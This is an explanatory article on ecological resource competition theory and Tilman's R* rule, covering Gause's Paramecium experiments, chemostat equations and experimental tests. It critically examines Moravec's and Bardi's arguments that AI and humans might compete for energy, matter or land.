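# Resource competition theory and whether humans and AI need the same limiting resources

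## Competition for resources, and why the question is asked about AI

Resource competition theory is the branch of ecology that studies how organisms harm one another by using up something they all need. Its best-known result is the R* rule (pronounced "R star") of the American ecologist David Tilman. Under this rule, when a single resource limits several populations, the one that can persist at the lowest level of that resource should displace the others. Ecologists developed the theory for algae, grasses and microbes. Since the 1990s, a few writers on technology have similarly argued that people and artificial intelligence both need energy, metals and land, and that the more efficient user might leave the other with too little to live on.

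A population is a group of individuals of the same kind that live in one place and use the same supplies, such as the pigeons in a town square. Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, defined a resource as something that the population consumes and that raises its growth rate when more is available, at least over some range. The crumbs under the café tables are a resource for the pigeons. The warmth of the square also raises their growth rate, but it is not a resource, because a pigeon that enjoys it leaves no less for the others. Consumption includes more than eating. A pair of pigeons consumes a nesting ledge by occupying it, because other pairs can't use it.

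A limiting resource is the one whose scarcity currently holds growth down. If a lawn stays pale however much it is watered but turns green after a dose of nitrogen fertiliser, nitrogen was the limiting resource. Once the lawn has enough nitrogen, water may become limiting. Two populations can therefore use the same resource without meaningfully competing for it, as long as it limits neither of them. People and wood stoves both consume oxygen, for example, but outdoors there is enough for both.

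Ecologists also distinguish two ways that competitors harm each other. In exploitation, one uses up a resource the other needs, as when finches empty a garden feeder before the tits arrive. In interference, one directly prevents the other from using the resource, as when a magpie chases tits away from a full feeder. An observer can predict the result of exploitation from the amount of seed left, but not the result of interference, because the tits may go hungry even when seed is plentiful. Tilman's 1980 theory covers only exploitation, since it explicitly assumes that species affect each other only through the resources they use. It therefore would not cover an AI system attacking people, or people switching AI systems off.

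### Gause's experiment

By the early 1930s several mathematicians, among them Vito Volterra in Italy and Alfred Lotka in the United States, had shown mathematically that if one of two competing species has any advantage, it will drive the other out completely. Field naturalists could hardly check this, because a real habitat contains many niches, or ways of living, and the species with the advantage in one niche may not have it in the next. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence*, described an attempt to build a habitat with only one niche.

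Gause studied competition between *Paramecium caudatum* and *Paramecium aurelia*, single-celled animals that eat bacteria. He put twenty of each into small tubes holding five cubic centimetres of a salt solution in which the bacteria could not multiply, so he controlled the food supply. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge and replaced the old liquid with fresh liquid containing a standard dose of bacteria. He also removed a tenth of each culture each day, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. The experiment ran for 25 days. Both species increased for about the first eight days, while there was still unused food. After that, *P. aurelia*, the much smaller species, increased while *P. caudatum* declined.

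Gause was not satisfied that food alone explained this, and ran a second series with fewer bacteria in a better-balanced solution. Doubling the food raised the volume of *P. caudatum* growing alone from 64 units to 137, and that of *P. aurelia* from 105 to 195, showing clearly that food was the limiting resource. On the smaller ration, *P. aurelia* also had the higher potential growth rate, 1.12 a day against 0.79. In the mixed tubes, the two species had taken up all the food by the fifth day, and from then on the daily removal of a tenth of the culture determined the outcome. Each removal freed a little food. *P. aurelia* grew back faster, so it replaced its own losses and also took part of *P. caudatum*'s share of the food.

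On the growth curves that Gause fitted, with a tenth of each population lost every day, *P. caudatum* stops growing when the two species together have taken up about 87 per cent of the food supply, and *P. aurelia* stops at about 91 per cent. Between those two levels, *P. aurelia* is still growing while *P. caudatum* is shrinking. The R* rule later formalized this mechanism.

The result is less general than its fame suggests. Gause tentatively attributed *P. aurelia*'s greater success on the same ration to its tolerance of the waste products of the particular bacterium that served as food. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) then compared the same two species under other conditions and found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. They concluded that *P. caudatum*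 has the advantage if rapid use of food decides the contest, and that *P. aurelia* wins if resistance to waste does.

*P. caudatum* did not always lose to a related species. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of Gause's work, describes both the famous pairing with *P. aurelia* and one with a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, in which both species survived. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* fed mainly on floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast. Before applying Gause's result to a new pair of competitors, one has to determine which of these two pairings it resembles.

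### Naming the resource

Gause described competition with equations that Lotka and Volterra had each worked out. For the first of two species the equation is

dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, b₁ is the first species' growth rate when there is room to spare, and K₁ is the largest population the place will support. The competition is all in α, the number of places for the first species that each individual of the second takes up.

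The equation doesn't explain why α has the value it does. Researchers usually measure it by growing the two species together, so they have already seen the outcome by the time they have the value, and a value found under one set of conditions may be useless under another. When Gause grew *Paramecium* with *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, in a thin oatmeal broth, each *Stylonychia* took the place of 5.5 *Paramecium*, while each *Paramecium* took the place of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* strongly depressed *Stylonychia* and was barely affected in return. The equation could not have predicted this reversal. Tilman accepted such equations as a valid account of competition at a steady state, but judged them "more descriptive than predictive".

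A second line of work compared the number of species with the number of resources. In *Competitive Exclusion* (1980), Armstrong and McGehee credit Volterra with apparently the first mathematical model to suggest that species limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely. Later authors, beginning with Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins in 1964, extended this to the claim that *n* species cannot coexist on fewer than *n* resources. This limits how many species can coexist, but predicting which ones will persist requires knowing how each species benefits from a resource and how it uses that resource up. MacArthur published a model of this kind in 1972 but, according to Tilman, warned that ecologists would have to design such models anew for every species and would lose the generality of the older equations.

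Tilman's answer was to sort resources into a small number of classes, according to whether one can stand in for another in supporting growth. The classification extends a piece of microeconomics, the theory of how consumers trade one good off against another, which other ecologists had brought into the field a few years before. Given the class, a prediction needs three further kinds of information: how fast each species consumes the resources, how fast the environment supplies them, and how fast each species dies. With one resource, the growth of a population comes down to

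(1/N) × dN/dt = f(R) − m

where R is the level of the resource, f(R) is the rate at which each member of the population adds new members at that level, and m is the loss rate, the share of the population lost per unit of time.

The equation no longer contains α or the rival's numbers, because a rival can do harm only by lowering R. An experimenter can measure both f and m on a species growing alone, so naming the resource makes it possible to predict the outcome of a contest before the two species have met. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, described papers from 1976 and 1977 as the first experimental demonstration that theory could predict the outcome of an interaction between species. In a 1982 book, Tilman argued that the theory was also consistent with some 120 years of results from the Park Grass Experiments, a set of long-running trials on an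 English hay meadow. Consistency with old results is weaker support than a prediction made in advance, though a meadow is a much harder case than a tube.

### How the question reached AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the argument about machines in his late-1990s book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Many readers will know it from *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay that quotes the passage at length. Its author, Bill Joy, was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Moravec writes that when the isthmus of Panama joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. He argues that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy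 and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people who could not afford the necessities of life would die out.

The word "incidentally" is important because Moravec's robots bid against other robots, and people lose because they buy in the same market. This is exploitation competition, in which high prices deprive people of resources as an empty feeder deprives birds of food. Moravec also notes that real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and taxes on robot labour could keep people in comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

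In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected voters to tax automated companies and use the proceeds to pay themselves pensions, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. Robots would not be able to vote, so Moravec called the vote one of the very few advantages people would keep. The taxes would also help push large facilities off the Earth. In space, beyond voters' control, an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably lose its materials and energy to them. Moravec thought this would rarely involve war because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", according to a remark archived by Elon University.

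The passage in *Robot* is incomplete as an ecological argument because Moravec never says what the two groups were short of. He attributes the northern mammals' success to slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems. (Opossums, which are marsupials, are still common in South America, and one species ranges as far north as Canada.) The phrase "matter, energy, and space" is hardly more specific, since it covers everything. Like the α in the older equations, the analogy records that one side won but gives no way to tell whether another pair of competitors, short of different resources, would end the same way.

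Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist who writes about resource depletion, came closer to naming a shared limiting resource in 2026. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the help of the AI model Claude, Bardi starts from Gause's principle and argues that it requires no intentions on either side. Some bacterial lineages persist without wanting to survive. Developers copy and adapt the AI models that perform well and discard the rest, which Bardi considers enough for selection. AI runs on electricity, and Bardi expects most of that to come from solar panels. People get most of their food from farmland. Panels and crops both need sunlit land, so people risk being "paneled out", or losing farmland to solar panels.

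People need food and computers need electricity, so the two sides compete for the land used to produce both. Whether that conflict is serious depends on whether land is what limits each of them. Bardi does not establish that it is, and goes on to suggest that the two might settle in different territories. The essay's case that AI would win is also loose. Bardi says that AI systems think faster and calculate more than people, which may well be true, but thinking faster is different from being able to keep going on less land.

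If AI has anything like a population in the ecologist's sense, the best candidate is the stock of working hardware with power running to it. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers that costs next to nothing to copy but is expensive to run. In late 2026, models run mainly in data centres, which house thousands of specialised chips along with memory, cabling and cooling equipment. Nvidia designs many of the chips and large cloud companies such as Google design others; a few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones. The power comes from public grids and, at some sites, from on-site generators. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the building, while AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of what they use and cover the rent from customers' fees and investors' money. Chips fail or become outdated within years, and somebody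 then has to buy new ones. Purchases add to the stock of hardware and scrapping reduces it, and for now people decide on both.

Ecological theory can be applied to that stock and to people only if something specific limits each of them. Does scarcity of the same resource limit both, and if so, which could persist on less of it? Or do people and AI live on supplies separate enough for both to persist, as the bacteria and yeast were in Gause's tubes?

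## The R* rule: how one limiting resource picks a winner

The easiest place to follow two populations competing for one resource is a chemostat, a stirred vessel in which biologists grow algae or bacteria. As Hsu (1993) describes in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems*, a pump feeds the vessel at a steady rate with a solution that contains plenty of every nutrient except one. Liquid leaves at the same rate, carrying away cells and unused nutrient. Hsu compares the chemostat to "a very simple lake". A population persists in the vessel only if its cells divide as fast as the outflow removes them. Gause imposed the same condition by hand when he removed a tenth of each culture every day.

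### The equations

Suppose that two populations, A and B, share the vessel. Three equations describe what happens:

dN₁/dt = N₁ × (f₁(R) − m)

dN₂/dt = N₂ × (f₂(R) − m)

dR/dt = a(S − R) − q₁f₁(R)N₁ − q₂f₂(R)N₂

N₁ is the size of A and N₂ the size of B. R is the level of unconsumed limiting resource in the vessel. As before, f(R) is the growth rate per member and m is the loss rate. A population grows when f(R) is greater than m and shrinks when f(R) is less than m.

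The third equation tracks the resource. S is the supply point, the level the resource would reach if nothing consumed it. Tilman's term a(S − R) means that the resource recovers faster the further consumers have drawn it down, at a rate set by the constant a. Each new member of a population takes q units of resource to make, so A consumes q₁f₁(R)N₁ units a day. In a chemostat, a equals m because the same flow brings in the nutrient and removes the cells, but the two usually differ in a field or forest.

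That leaves the shape of f. Biologists usually use a curve named after the French biologist Jacques Monod:

f(R) = μmax × R / (K + R)

Here μmax is the growth rate when the resource is unlimited, and K is the resource level at which the population grows at half that rate. (This K is unrelated to K₁ in Gause's equation, the largest population a place could support.) Doubling the resource nearly doubles growth when R is far below K, but hardly changes it when R is far above K. Growth can fall at very high resource levels, since too much nitrogen, for example, damages roots. But LibreTexts' *Resource competition*, a textbook chapter, points out that consumers normally keep the resource well below such levels, so the theory can ignore that part of the curve.

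### Deriving R*

R* is the resource level at which gains equal losses. To find it, set f(R) equal to m and solve for R:

μmax × R / (K + R) = m

μmax × R = m × K + m × R

R × (μmax − m) = m × K

R* = K × m / (μmax − m)

If μmax is no greater than m, the population dies out however much resource there is. Rapaport and Veruete (2017), in *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat*, call R* the break-even concentration and treat it as infinite in this case.

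A population can lower its R* by growing well when the resource is scarce (a low K), growing fast when it is plentiful (a high μmax), or losing fewer members (a low m). The formula doesn't contain S, a or q. LibreTexts suggests measuring R* by planting twenty pots of sterile soil, giving each a different amount of nitrogen, and finding the smallest amount on which the plants survive.

Another way to find R* is to let one population settle by itself and measure how much of the resource remains. If R is above R*, the population grows and consumes more, which brings R down. If R is below R*, the population shrinks and R recovers. Either way, a population living alone eventually brings the resource to its own R*.

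### Why the lower R* wins

Let A have a μmax of 1.0 per day and a K of 4, and let B have a μmax of 0.6 and a K of 1. A grows faster when the resource is plentiful, and B does better when it is scarce. With a loss rate of 0.25 per day, the formula gives

A: R* = 4 × 0.25 / (1.0 − 0.25) = 1.33

B: R* = 1 × 0.25 / (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.71

A few cells of each now go into a vessel with a supply point of 10. The table gives their growth rates, before losses, at four resource levels.

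| Resource level | A's growth per day | B's growth per day | Result at a loss rate of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.55 | Both increase, A faster |
| 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | Both increase equally fast |
| 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.34 | A stands still, B increases |
| 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.25 | A declines, B stands still |

At first the resource stays near 10. A doubles about every day and a half and B about every two days and eight hours, so A takes a clear lead. As the cells multiply, they use up the resource. Once its level falls below 3.5, B grows faster than A. Near 1.33, A can only just replace its losses, but B still grows by about 9 per cent a day. The additional B cells also consume the resource and push its level below 1.33.

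From then on A loses more cells than it makes. Its decline leaves some resource unused, which would let A recover if it were alone, but B is still growing and consumes the surplus. While A outnumbers B, the resource stays only slightly below 1.33. As B becomes more common, the level falls gradually to 0.71 and stays there. At that level A shrinks by about 10 per cent a day, halving every week, and in the model this decline never reverses.

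The outcome doesn't depend on which population arrives first. Newcomers from A dwindle if B is established and the resource is at 0.71, while newcomers from B multiply if A is established and the resource is at 1.33. Rapaport and Veruete proved this for any number of populations in a chemostat and any growth curves that rise with the resource. As long as the population with the lowest R* is present and the supply point is above that R*, it eventually displaces every other population, though this takes longer if a competitor has a large head start.

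Their proof requires every population to have the same loss rate. Proofs for unequal loss rates go back to 1978 for Monod curves, but the problem was still open for growth curves of any rising shape when they wrote. Existing proofs cover the example used here.

### The loss rate can change the winner

If the pump runs twice as fast, the loss rate rises to 0.5 per day, and

A: R* = 4 × 0.5 / (1.0 − 0.5) = 4

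B: R* = 1 × 0.5 / (0.6 − 0.5) = 5

Now A wins. B can never grow faster than 0.6 per day, so it needs a rich supply of the resource to offset losses of 0.5, while A's maximum growth rate is still well above its losses. The winner changes at a loss rate of about 0.47, where both populations have an R* of 3.5, the level at which their growth curves cross. Above a loss rate of 0.6, B could not survive even by itself.

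So which population is the better competitor depends on the rate of loss, because a population's R* changes with it. An R* measured in still water may not apply in a fast stream.

Two populations in the same place may also have different loss rates, for instance if a grazing animal eats only one of them. Each population's formula then uses its own m. Suppose B still loses 0.25 of its members per day but A loses only 0.14. A's R* falls to 0.65, below B's 0.71, so A wins even though it is no better at finding or using the resource than before.

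### Fast growth, small needs, large numbers and high energy use

The population with the lower R* can do worse on more familiar measures of vigour, such as growth rate. In the first week of the example, with the resource still near 10, A multiplies about 26-fold and B about 8-fold, yet B eventually wins. Ecologists call a population like A an opportunist and one like B a gleaner. *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (Burkart, Willeke and Frey, 2022) explains that the opportunist may grow faster for a while, but under constant conditions the gleaner eventually suppresses it. Fast growth helps in the long run only to the extent that it lowers R*. It matters a lot when losses are heavy, which is why A wins at a loss rate of 0.5. When losses are very light, R* is roughly m × K / μmax, so a population with a modest μmax can easily win if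 its K is low enough.

Needing less of the resource per individual helps a population compete only if it allows growth at a lower resource level. Suppose that each B cell takes three units of the resource to make, against one for each A cell, while their growth curves stay as they were. B's R* is still 0.71, because q is not in the formula, and B still wins. B can keep the same growth curve because each of its cells takes up three times as much of the resource as it would if it needed only one unit, even from a very dilute solution. A smaller need will often allow growth at a lower resource level, since an organism that makes each offspring from less material can make more of them from the same intake. But that advantage already appears in the growth curve, so there is no need to count it again.

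With a supply point of 10, the winner, B, would settle at about 3.1 cells per unit of volume. Living alone, A would have reached about 8.7, nearly three times as many. Population size, whether measured early in the contest or in separate vessels, is therefore poor evidence about which will win.

Energy use has had more serious support as a predictor of which species wins. The maximum power principle, an older conjecture about how living systems develop, holds that the species that takes in the most energy has the greatest fitness. Ju and DeAngelis (2008) compared this principle with the R\* rule in *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem* and noted that simple models favour R\*.

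The two ideas can be hard to tell apart in a chemostat because, when the limiting resource is also the source of energy, the population that draws it down furthest also consumes the most of it. In the example, B uses 2.32 units a day at steady state, while A by itself would have used 2.17. The two ideas make different predictions when something other than energy is limiting. If A and B have unlimited sugar but very little nitrogen, a population that burns twice as much sugar gains no advantage unless the extra energy helps it live on less nitrogen or lose fewer cells.

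Ju and DeAngelis also suspected that simple models suit microbes better than larger plants, which can divide their energy between leaves, roots and wood. They considered the experimental support for the rule impressive, but nearly all of it came from microbial systems. They therefore modelled competing trees that divided their energy differently. The trees that put the most energy into roots reduced the soil nutrient furthest, but a different strategy gave the highest energy intake, and a third won the competition.

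This is weaker evidence against the R* rule than against the idea that one can predict whether any organism will displace its neighbours from some quantity it maximises alone. The model trees competed for light as well as nutrients, so a rule for one limiting resource did not strictly apply to them.

### A richer supply means more winners

If scarcity drives the loser out, adding more of the resource looks like the remedy. In this model it isn't. Once B is alone and its numbers are steady, its consumption equals the supply, so a(S − R*) = q × m × N. Rearranged, this gives

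N = a(S − R*) / (q × m)

In a chemostat a and m cancel, which leaves N = (S − R*) / q. If each B cell takes one unit of resource to make, a supply point of 10 supports a population of 9.3, and a supply point of 20 supports 19.3. All the extra supply goes into making more B cells, and the resource left in the water stays at 0.71, so an A cell is no better off.

If some of A are still alive when the supply improves, both populations grow as the resource level rises, and A may briefly grow faster. But B's growth brings the level back down to 0.71, and A starts to decline again from a somewhat higher population.

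The supply point determines which populations can survive. Below 0.71, both die out. Between 0.71 and 1.33, B can survive but A cannot, even without a competitor. Above 1.33, either could survive alone, but competition with B drives A extinct.

Putting more nutrient in the feed raises S but doesn't change the winner. Speeding up the pump also delivers more nutrient per day, but it washes out more cells too. In the earlier calculation, doubling the pump speed from 0.25 to 0.5 changed the winner from B to A because of the higher loss rate, not the extra nutrient.

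### What the rule assumes

A chemostat meets the following conditions more or less by design. Few places outside a laboratory meet all of them.

- The same single resource limits both populations throughout. If a second resource limits one of them, comparing two values of R* is no longer enough, and the populations may be able to coexist.
- The resource is well mixed, so that every individual faces the same level. Ju and DeAngelis (2010), in *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level and the R\*, rule*, modelled nutrients moving across a landscape and found that the best competitors there kept the local nutrient level as high as possible.
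- Conditions are constant, including the supply, the loss rates and the growth curves themselves. In a model by Burkart and colleagues, the resource repeatedly disappears and returns. Long enough gaps let the opportunist win, and somewhat shorter ones let both populations survive.
- Individuals harm one another only by consuming the resource. In Tilman's equations this holds within a population too, so members of B may starve each other but may not fight over space or poison the water.
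- The contest lasts long enough to reach its end. At a loss rate of 0.25, once B has drawn the resource down to 0.71, A needs about 70 days to fall to a thousandth of its numbers. At a loss rate of 0.5, where B is the loser, its decline is only about 2 per cent a day, and the same fall takes most of a year. If the two values of R* were exactly equal, neither population would ever exclude the other.

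Seventy days is between 17 and 18 times as long as the average cell stays in the vessel. If every rate slowed in proportion, competition between trees that live for a century would take more than 1,700 years to reach the same point.

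## How well the R* rule has held in experiments

In a fair test of the R* rule, the experimenter first grows each species alone, measures its R* for the resource that will run short, and predicts the winner. The two species then grow together at the same loss rate, with plenty of everything else they need, until one has almost disappeared or their numbers have stopped changing. Stopping sooner can give the wrong answer, because the eventual loser may lead at first, as A did in the chemostat example. Giving each species a head start in some trials also helps, because under the rule a head start should not affect the outcome.

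Interference between species can also spoil a test of the R* rule. *Predicting bacterial interaction outcomes from monoculture growth and supernatant assays* describes an attempt to predict how four species of bacteria would rank in competition from how well each grew alone. The prediction was right for three of them. The fourth grew only moderately well alone but beat all the others, and the liquid it had grown in strongly inhibited them. The ranking used general measures of growth instead of R*, so this was not a test of the rule, but an R* measured on that species alone would not have revealed the inhibition either.

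### Algae and bacteria

Tilman, who then spelled his name Titman, published the first tests in 1976 and a fuller account in 1977, based on 76 long-term competition experiments between two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Diatoms are single-celled algae that build their shells from silica, so they need dissolved silicate as well as phosphate. Growing alone, *Asterionella* reached half its top growth rate at about 0.04 micromoles of phosphate per litre, while *Cyclotella* needed about 0.25. *Asterionella* needed more silicate, about 3.9 micromoles per litre compared with about 1.4 for *Cyclotella*.

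The results matched the predictions from these figures. *Asterionella* displaced *Cyclotella* when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* displaced *Asterionella* when silicate limited both. Both survived on mixtures that left each short of a different nutrient. The change of winner is better evidence than either win alone, because one species being hardier overall wouldn't explain why the winner depended on which nutrient was scarce.

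Temperature can produce the same kind of switch. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports experiments in which *Asterionella* competed with another diatom, *Synedra ulna*, for silicate, the limiting resource, at temperatures from 8 to 24°C. Growth curves measured at each temperature correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would win below 20°C and *Synedra* above it. R* therefore varies with temperature as well as with the loss rate.

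In *Tests of Resource Competition Theory Using Four Species of Lake Michigan Algae*, Tilman (1981) tried every pairing of four species. The results "often agreed" with the predictions, which is a weaker claim than the one made for the first pair. According to *A density functional theory for ecology across scales*, a later paper that reused the data, some of the outcomes Tilman observed were transients, or passing states on the way to an equilibrium. The same models also predict the outcome when three or four of the algae grow together, but nobody had tested those predictions when the later paper appeared.

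Bacteria allow a stricter test because an experimenter can change one term of the formula for R* at a time. Hansen and Hubbell (1980), in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, used strains that could not make the amino acid tryptophan and had to take it from the water. They first grew *Escherichia coli* against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Pseudomonas* had a slightly higher maximum growth rate, 0.91 per hour against 0.81, but *E. coli* reached half its maximum rate on about a hundredth as much tryptophan. At the loss rate of 0.06 per hour, *E. coli* had an R* about 90 times lower, and it won.

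Hansen and Hubbell next grew two strains of *E. coli* that were equally good at finding scarce tryptophan but had different maximum growth rates, 0.68 and 0.96 per hour. The faster strain had the lower R* and won. It was also sensitive to the antibiotic nalidixic acid, which the other strain resisted. In a third experiment, they added just enough of the antibiotic to slow the faster strain until the two R* values were nearly equal, and both strains persisted for as long as the experiment ran. Few rival theories would have predicted that a small dose of antibiotic would let both strains survive.

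Light is a more awkward resource. It can't be stirred, and cells near the surface shade those below. In laboratory contests, Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999), in *Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species*, nevertheless found that the species able to survive alone in the dimmest light did best in mixed company. (Phytoplankton are the algae and other tiny organisms that drift in water and live by photosynthesis.)

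Dufour, Garczarek and colleagues (2025), in *Competition for light color between marine Synechococcus strains*, tested three strains of a very common ocean bacterium under one colour of light at a time. One strain specialises in blue light and one in green, while the third can adjust its pigments to suit either. The researchers fitted a competition model to cultures of each strain alone, used it to predict how the strains would compete, and confirmed the predictions by growing all three together. The adjustable strain was at a disadvantage in dim light but beat both specialists in bright blue light. Most of the cultures were run in duplicate. The researchers note that many earlier chemostat studies of competition had no replicates because such experiments are so demanding, so some of the evidence supporting the rule comes from single vessels.

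Some experiments did not measure R* but support the broader idea behind the rule, that studying each species alone can predict which will win in competition. In *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms*, Siegel, Baker and colleagues (2020) grew two marine diatoms in small tubes at 17 temperatures between 9 and 35°C. The growth rates of each species alone predicted the winner well. With plenty of nitrogen, *Phaeodactylum tricornutum* had the advantage below 18.8°C and *Thalassiosira pseudonana* had it above. With little nitrogen, the switch came at 25.3°C, so the winner at 22°C depended on how much nitrogen there was.

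The nitrogen-rich half of that experiment did not test the R* rule, though. Siegel and colleagues diluted those cultures whenever they reached about 5 per cent of the density they could have attained, so no nutrient ever ran short and the faster grower was bound to pull ahead. They also cite an earlier study of six phytoplankton species, in which phosphorus uptake measured on each species alone predicted the winner in 71 per cent of contests, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

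### Water fleas

Algae and bacteria multiply by dividing, so their cells are much alike, but an animal population contains young and old, which eat different amounts and die at different rates. The R* rule held in a 1988 test on rotifers, microscopic animals that eat algae, but young rotifers differ little from adults. In *Shifts in competition outcomes between two Daphnia species*, Feniova, Dzialowski and colleagues (2025) chose a harder case, water fleas, which are small crustaceans that also filter algae from the water.

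The researchers used the large *Daphnia magna* and the small *Daphnia longispina*, which has about a fifth of its body mass. To measure R*, they raised single animals at three concentrations of food, recorded when each first reproduced and how many young it had, and calculated the growth rate of a population of such animals. They fitted a line through the three growth rates to find the food level at which growth would be zero. They did this twice, once with phosphorus-rich algae and once with algae that had about an eighth as much phosphorus per unit of carbon.

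Large species are supposed to need more phosphorus, so Feniova and colleagues expected the larger *D. magna* to win on phosphorus-rich algae and *D. longispina* to win on phosphorus-poor algae. The R* values correctly predicted the opposite. Over 60 days, or about six generations, *D. longispina* dominated on the rich diet and *D. magna* on the poor one. The experimenters moved all the animals to sterile jars with fresh water every day, because bacteria growing in the jars would have been a second food.

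One of their other measurements fits the rule less well. The better competitor should leave less food behind when it lives alone. In single-species jars, *D. longispina* left more algae than *D. magna* on both diets, so *D. magna* should have won both contests, but it lost on the rich diet. The experimenters fed the animals twice a day, so the food level was never constant, and they estimated the algae from the chlorophyll in the water. Either could explain the mismatch, but the two standard ways of measuring R* gave different results here, and only one correctly predicted the winner.

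Feniova and colleagues also ran a computer model with their measurements and raised the food supply. *D. magna*, which can produce more young when food is plentiful, then dominated the first population peak even on the phosphorus-rich diet, and the two species were about equally common at the second peak. They concluded that R* predicts the winner only when the food supply is low. But the simulated populations were still going through booms and crashes, so although the result shows that R* is a poor guide to which species is ahead during a boom, it does not show which would have been left at the end.

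### Prairie grasses

Tests on land take years. In *Competition Among Grasses Along a Nitrogen Gradient*, Wedin and Tilman (1993) grew four perennial grasses for five years, alone and in pairs, on soils ranging from pure sand to pure black soil. They measured the nitrogen each species left in the soil when it grew alone and compared this with the outcomes in the mixed plots.

| Pair of grasses | Nitrate left in the soil when grown alone | Result by the fifth year |
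|---|---|---|
| Little bluestem and Kentucky bluegrass | Less under little bluestem | Little bluestem displaced or greatly reduced the other |
| Little bluestem and quackgrass | Less under little bluestem | Little bluestem displaced or greatly reduced the other |
| Quackgrass and rough bentgrass | Less under quackgrass | Quackgrass displaced or greatly reduced the other |
| Quackgrass and Kentucky bluegrass | No difference | Neither displaced the other |

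R* values for nitrate predicted all four results. But plants also take up nitrogen as ammonium, and the last pair's R* values did differ when the two forms were added together. If Wedin and Tilman had used total available nitrogen, they would have predicted a winner that had not appeared after five years. The experiment may have been too short, since exclusion is slow when the difference in R* is small. Still, whether the rule predicted all four results depends partly on which form of nitrogen is counted as the resource.

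The experiment's main strength is its variety of starting conditions. In some plots Wedin and Tilman sowed both species together. In others they sowed one into a year-old stand of the other, or let two established stands grow side by side for a year and then removed the divider between them. Little bluestem won under all these conditions. If plants had competed for nitrogen by getting to it first, the species already established should have stayed dominant.

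The pattern did not hold on fertilised plots, where plants grew thick, dead litter piled up, and little light reached the ground. Little bluestem did worse against both of its rivals, and for three of the four pairs the outcome after five years depended on how the competition had started. Wedin and Tilman could not rule out that plants compete for light by pre-emption, with taller plants catching it before it reaches shorter ones.

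In *Resource use patterns predict long-term outcomes of plant competition*, Dybzinski and Tilman (2007) therefore measured light as well as nitrate. Their experiment lasted 11 years and covered eight pairings of six prairie species. They grew each species alone to measure its R* for nitrate and the equivalent for light, called I*. In six of the pairs, one species had the lower value for both resources, and it excluded the other. In the other two, each species had the lower value for one resource and both survived, though Dybzinski and Tilman were unsure whether resource competition was the only reason.

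Eight correct predictions out of eight is impressive, but each of the six winners was the better competitor for both nitrate and light, so we can't tell from the wins alone which resource decided them. The speed of the exclusions gives a little evidence. Exclusion took longer when the two species were closer in R* or I*. Differences in R* affected the speed more on soils poor in nitrogen, and differences in I* affected it more on rich soils, where the plants cast deeper shade. We would expect this pattern if each resource mattered most where it was scarcest.

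Conditions in the plots also favored the theory much more than those in a real prairie would. Dybzinski and Tilman made the soil uniform, sowed seed densely, watered regularly, and kept disturbance and grazing low. Only a few of their species pairs coexisted, whereas many species coexist in natural grassland. They inferred from this that other mechanisms help maintain grassland diversity. So even when the rule predicts the outcome in a prepared plot, it may not predict which plants grow in a nearby meadow.

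### The dispute over the count

In 2005, Miller and colleagues reviewed tests of Tilman's theory in *The American Naturalist*. They examined 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's 1980 article or 1982 book and found only 26 studies that adequately tested any of the theory's predictions. Those studies contained 42 tests, of which 31 supported the theory. For the R* prediction, they counted eight studies in favour and five against.

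Eight out of thirteen is not much of a record for a rule that names winners. If each study had been a single guess between two species, coin-tossing would do at least that well about 29 per cent of the time. (This is a rough comparison, since many studies ran several contests.)

Wilson and colleagues (2007) knew some of the five unfavourable studies well and thought the review had misjudged them. In *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R\* Concept?*, they re-read all thirteen studies and found that twelve supported the prediction, while the conditions in the other did not allow a proper test. They added that the literature on microbes and aquatic life contained many other experiments that supported it. Gallego and Narwani (2022), in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, counted 25 phytoplankton studies from Wilson and colleagues'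 comment, 23 of which strongly supported the theory.

In their recount, Wilson and colleagues set aside only one failed test for not meeting a condition of the rule. This matters because the rule could never fail if reviewers could set aside any failed test for that reason. At least four other studies moved from unfavourable to favourable, so most of the disagreement was about what those experiments had found.

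Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, replied by restating the main conclusions of their review, which did not include the score of eight to five. They agreed that most well-conducted experiments support the theory. But they complained that few papers had tested it properly, that most tests used freshwater algae or plants in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems, and that several predictions, especially those about supply and consumption rates, remained largely unexamined.

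The recount is probably more accurate for single-resource contests between microbes. The original review searched only papers that cited Tilman's work of 1980 and 1982, which excluded the founding experiments of 1976 and 1977 and would have missed microbiologists who tested the same idea without citing him. Neither count can include experiments that went unpublished because they gave no clear result, so the true success rate may be somewhat lower than twelve out of twelve.

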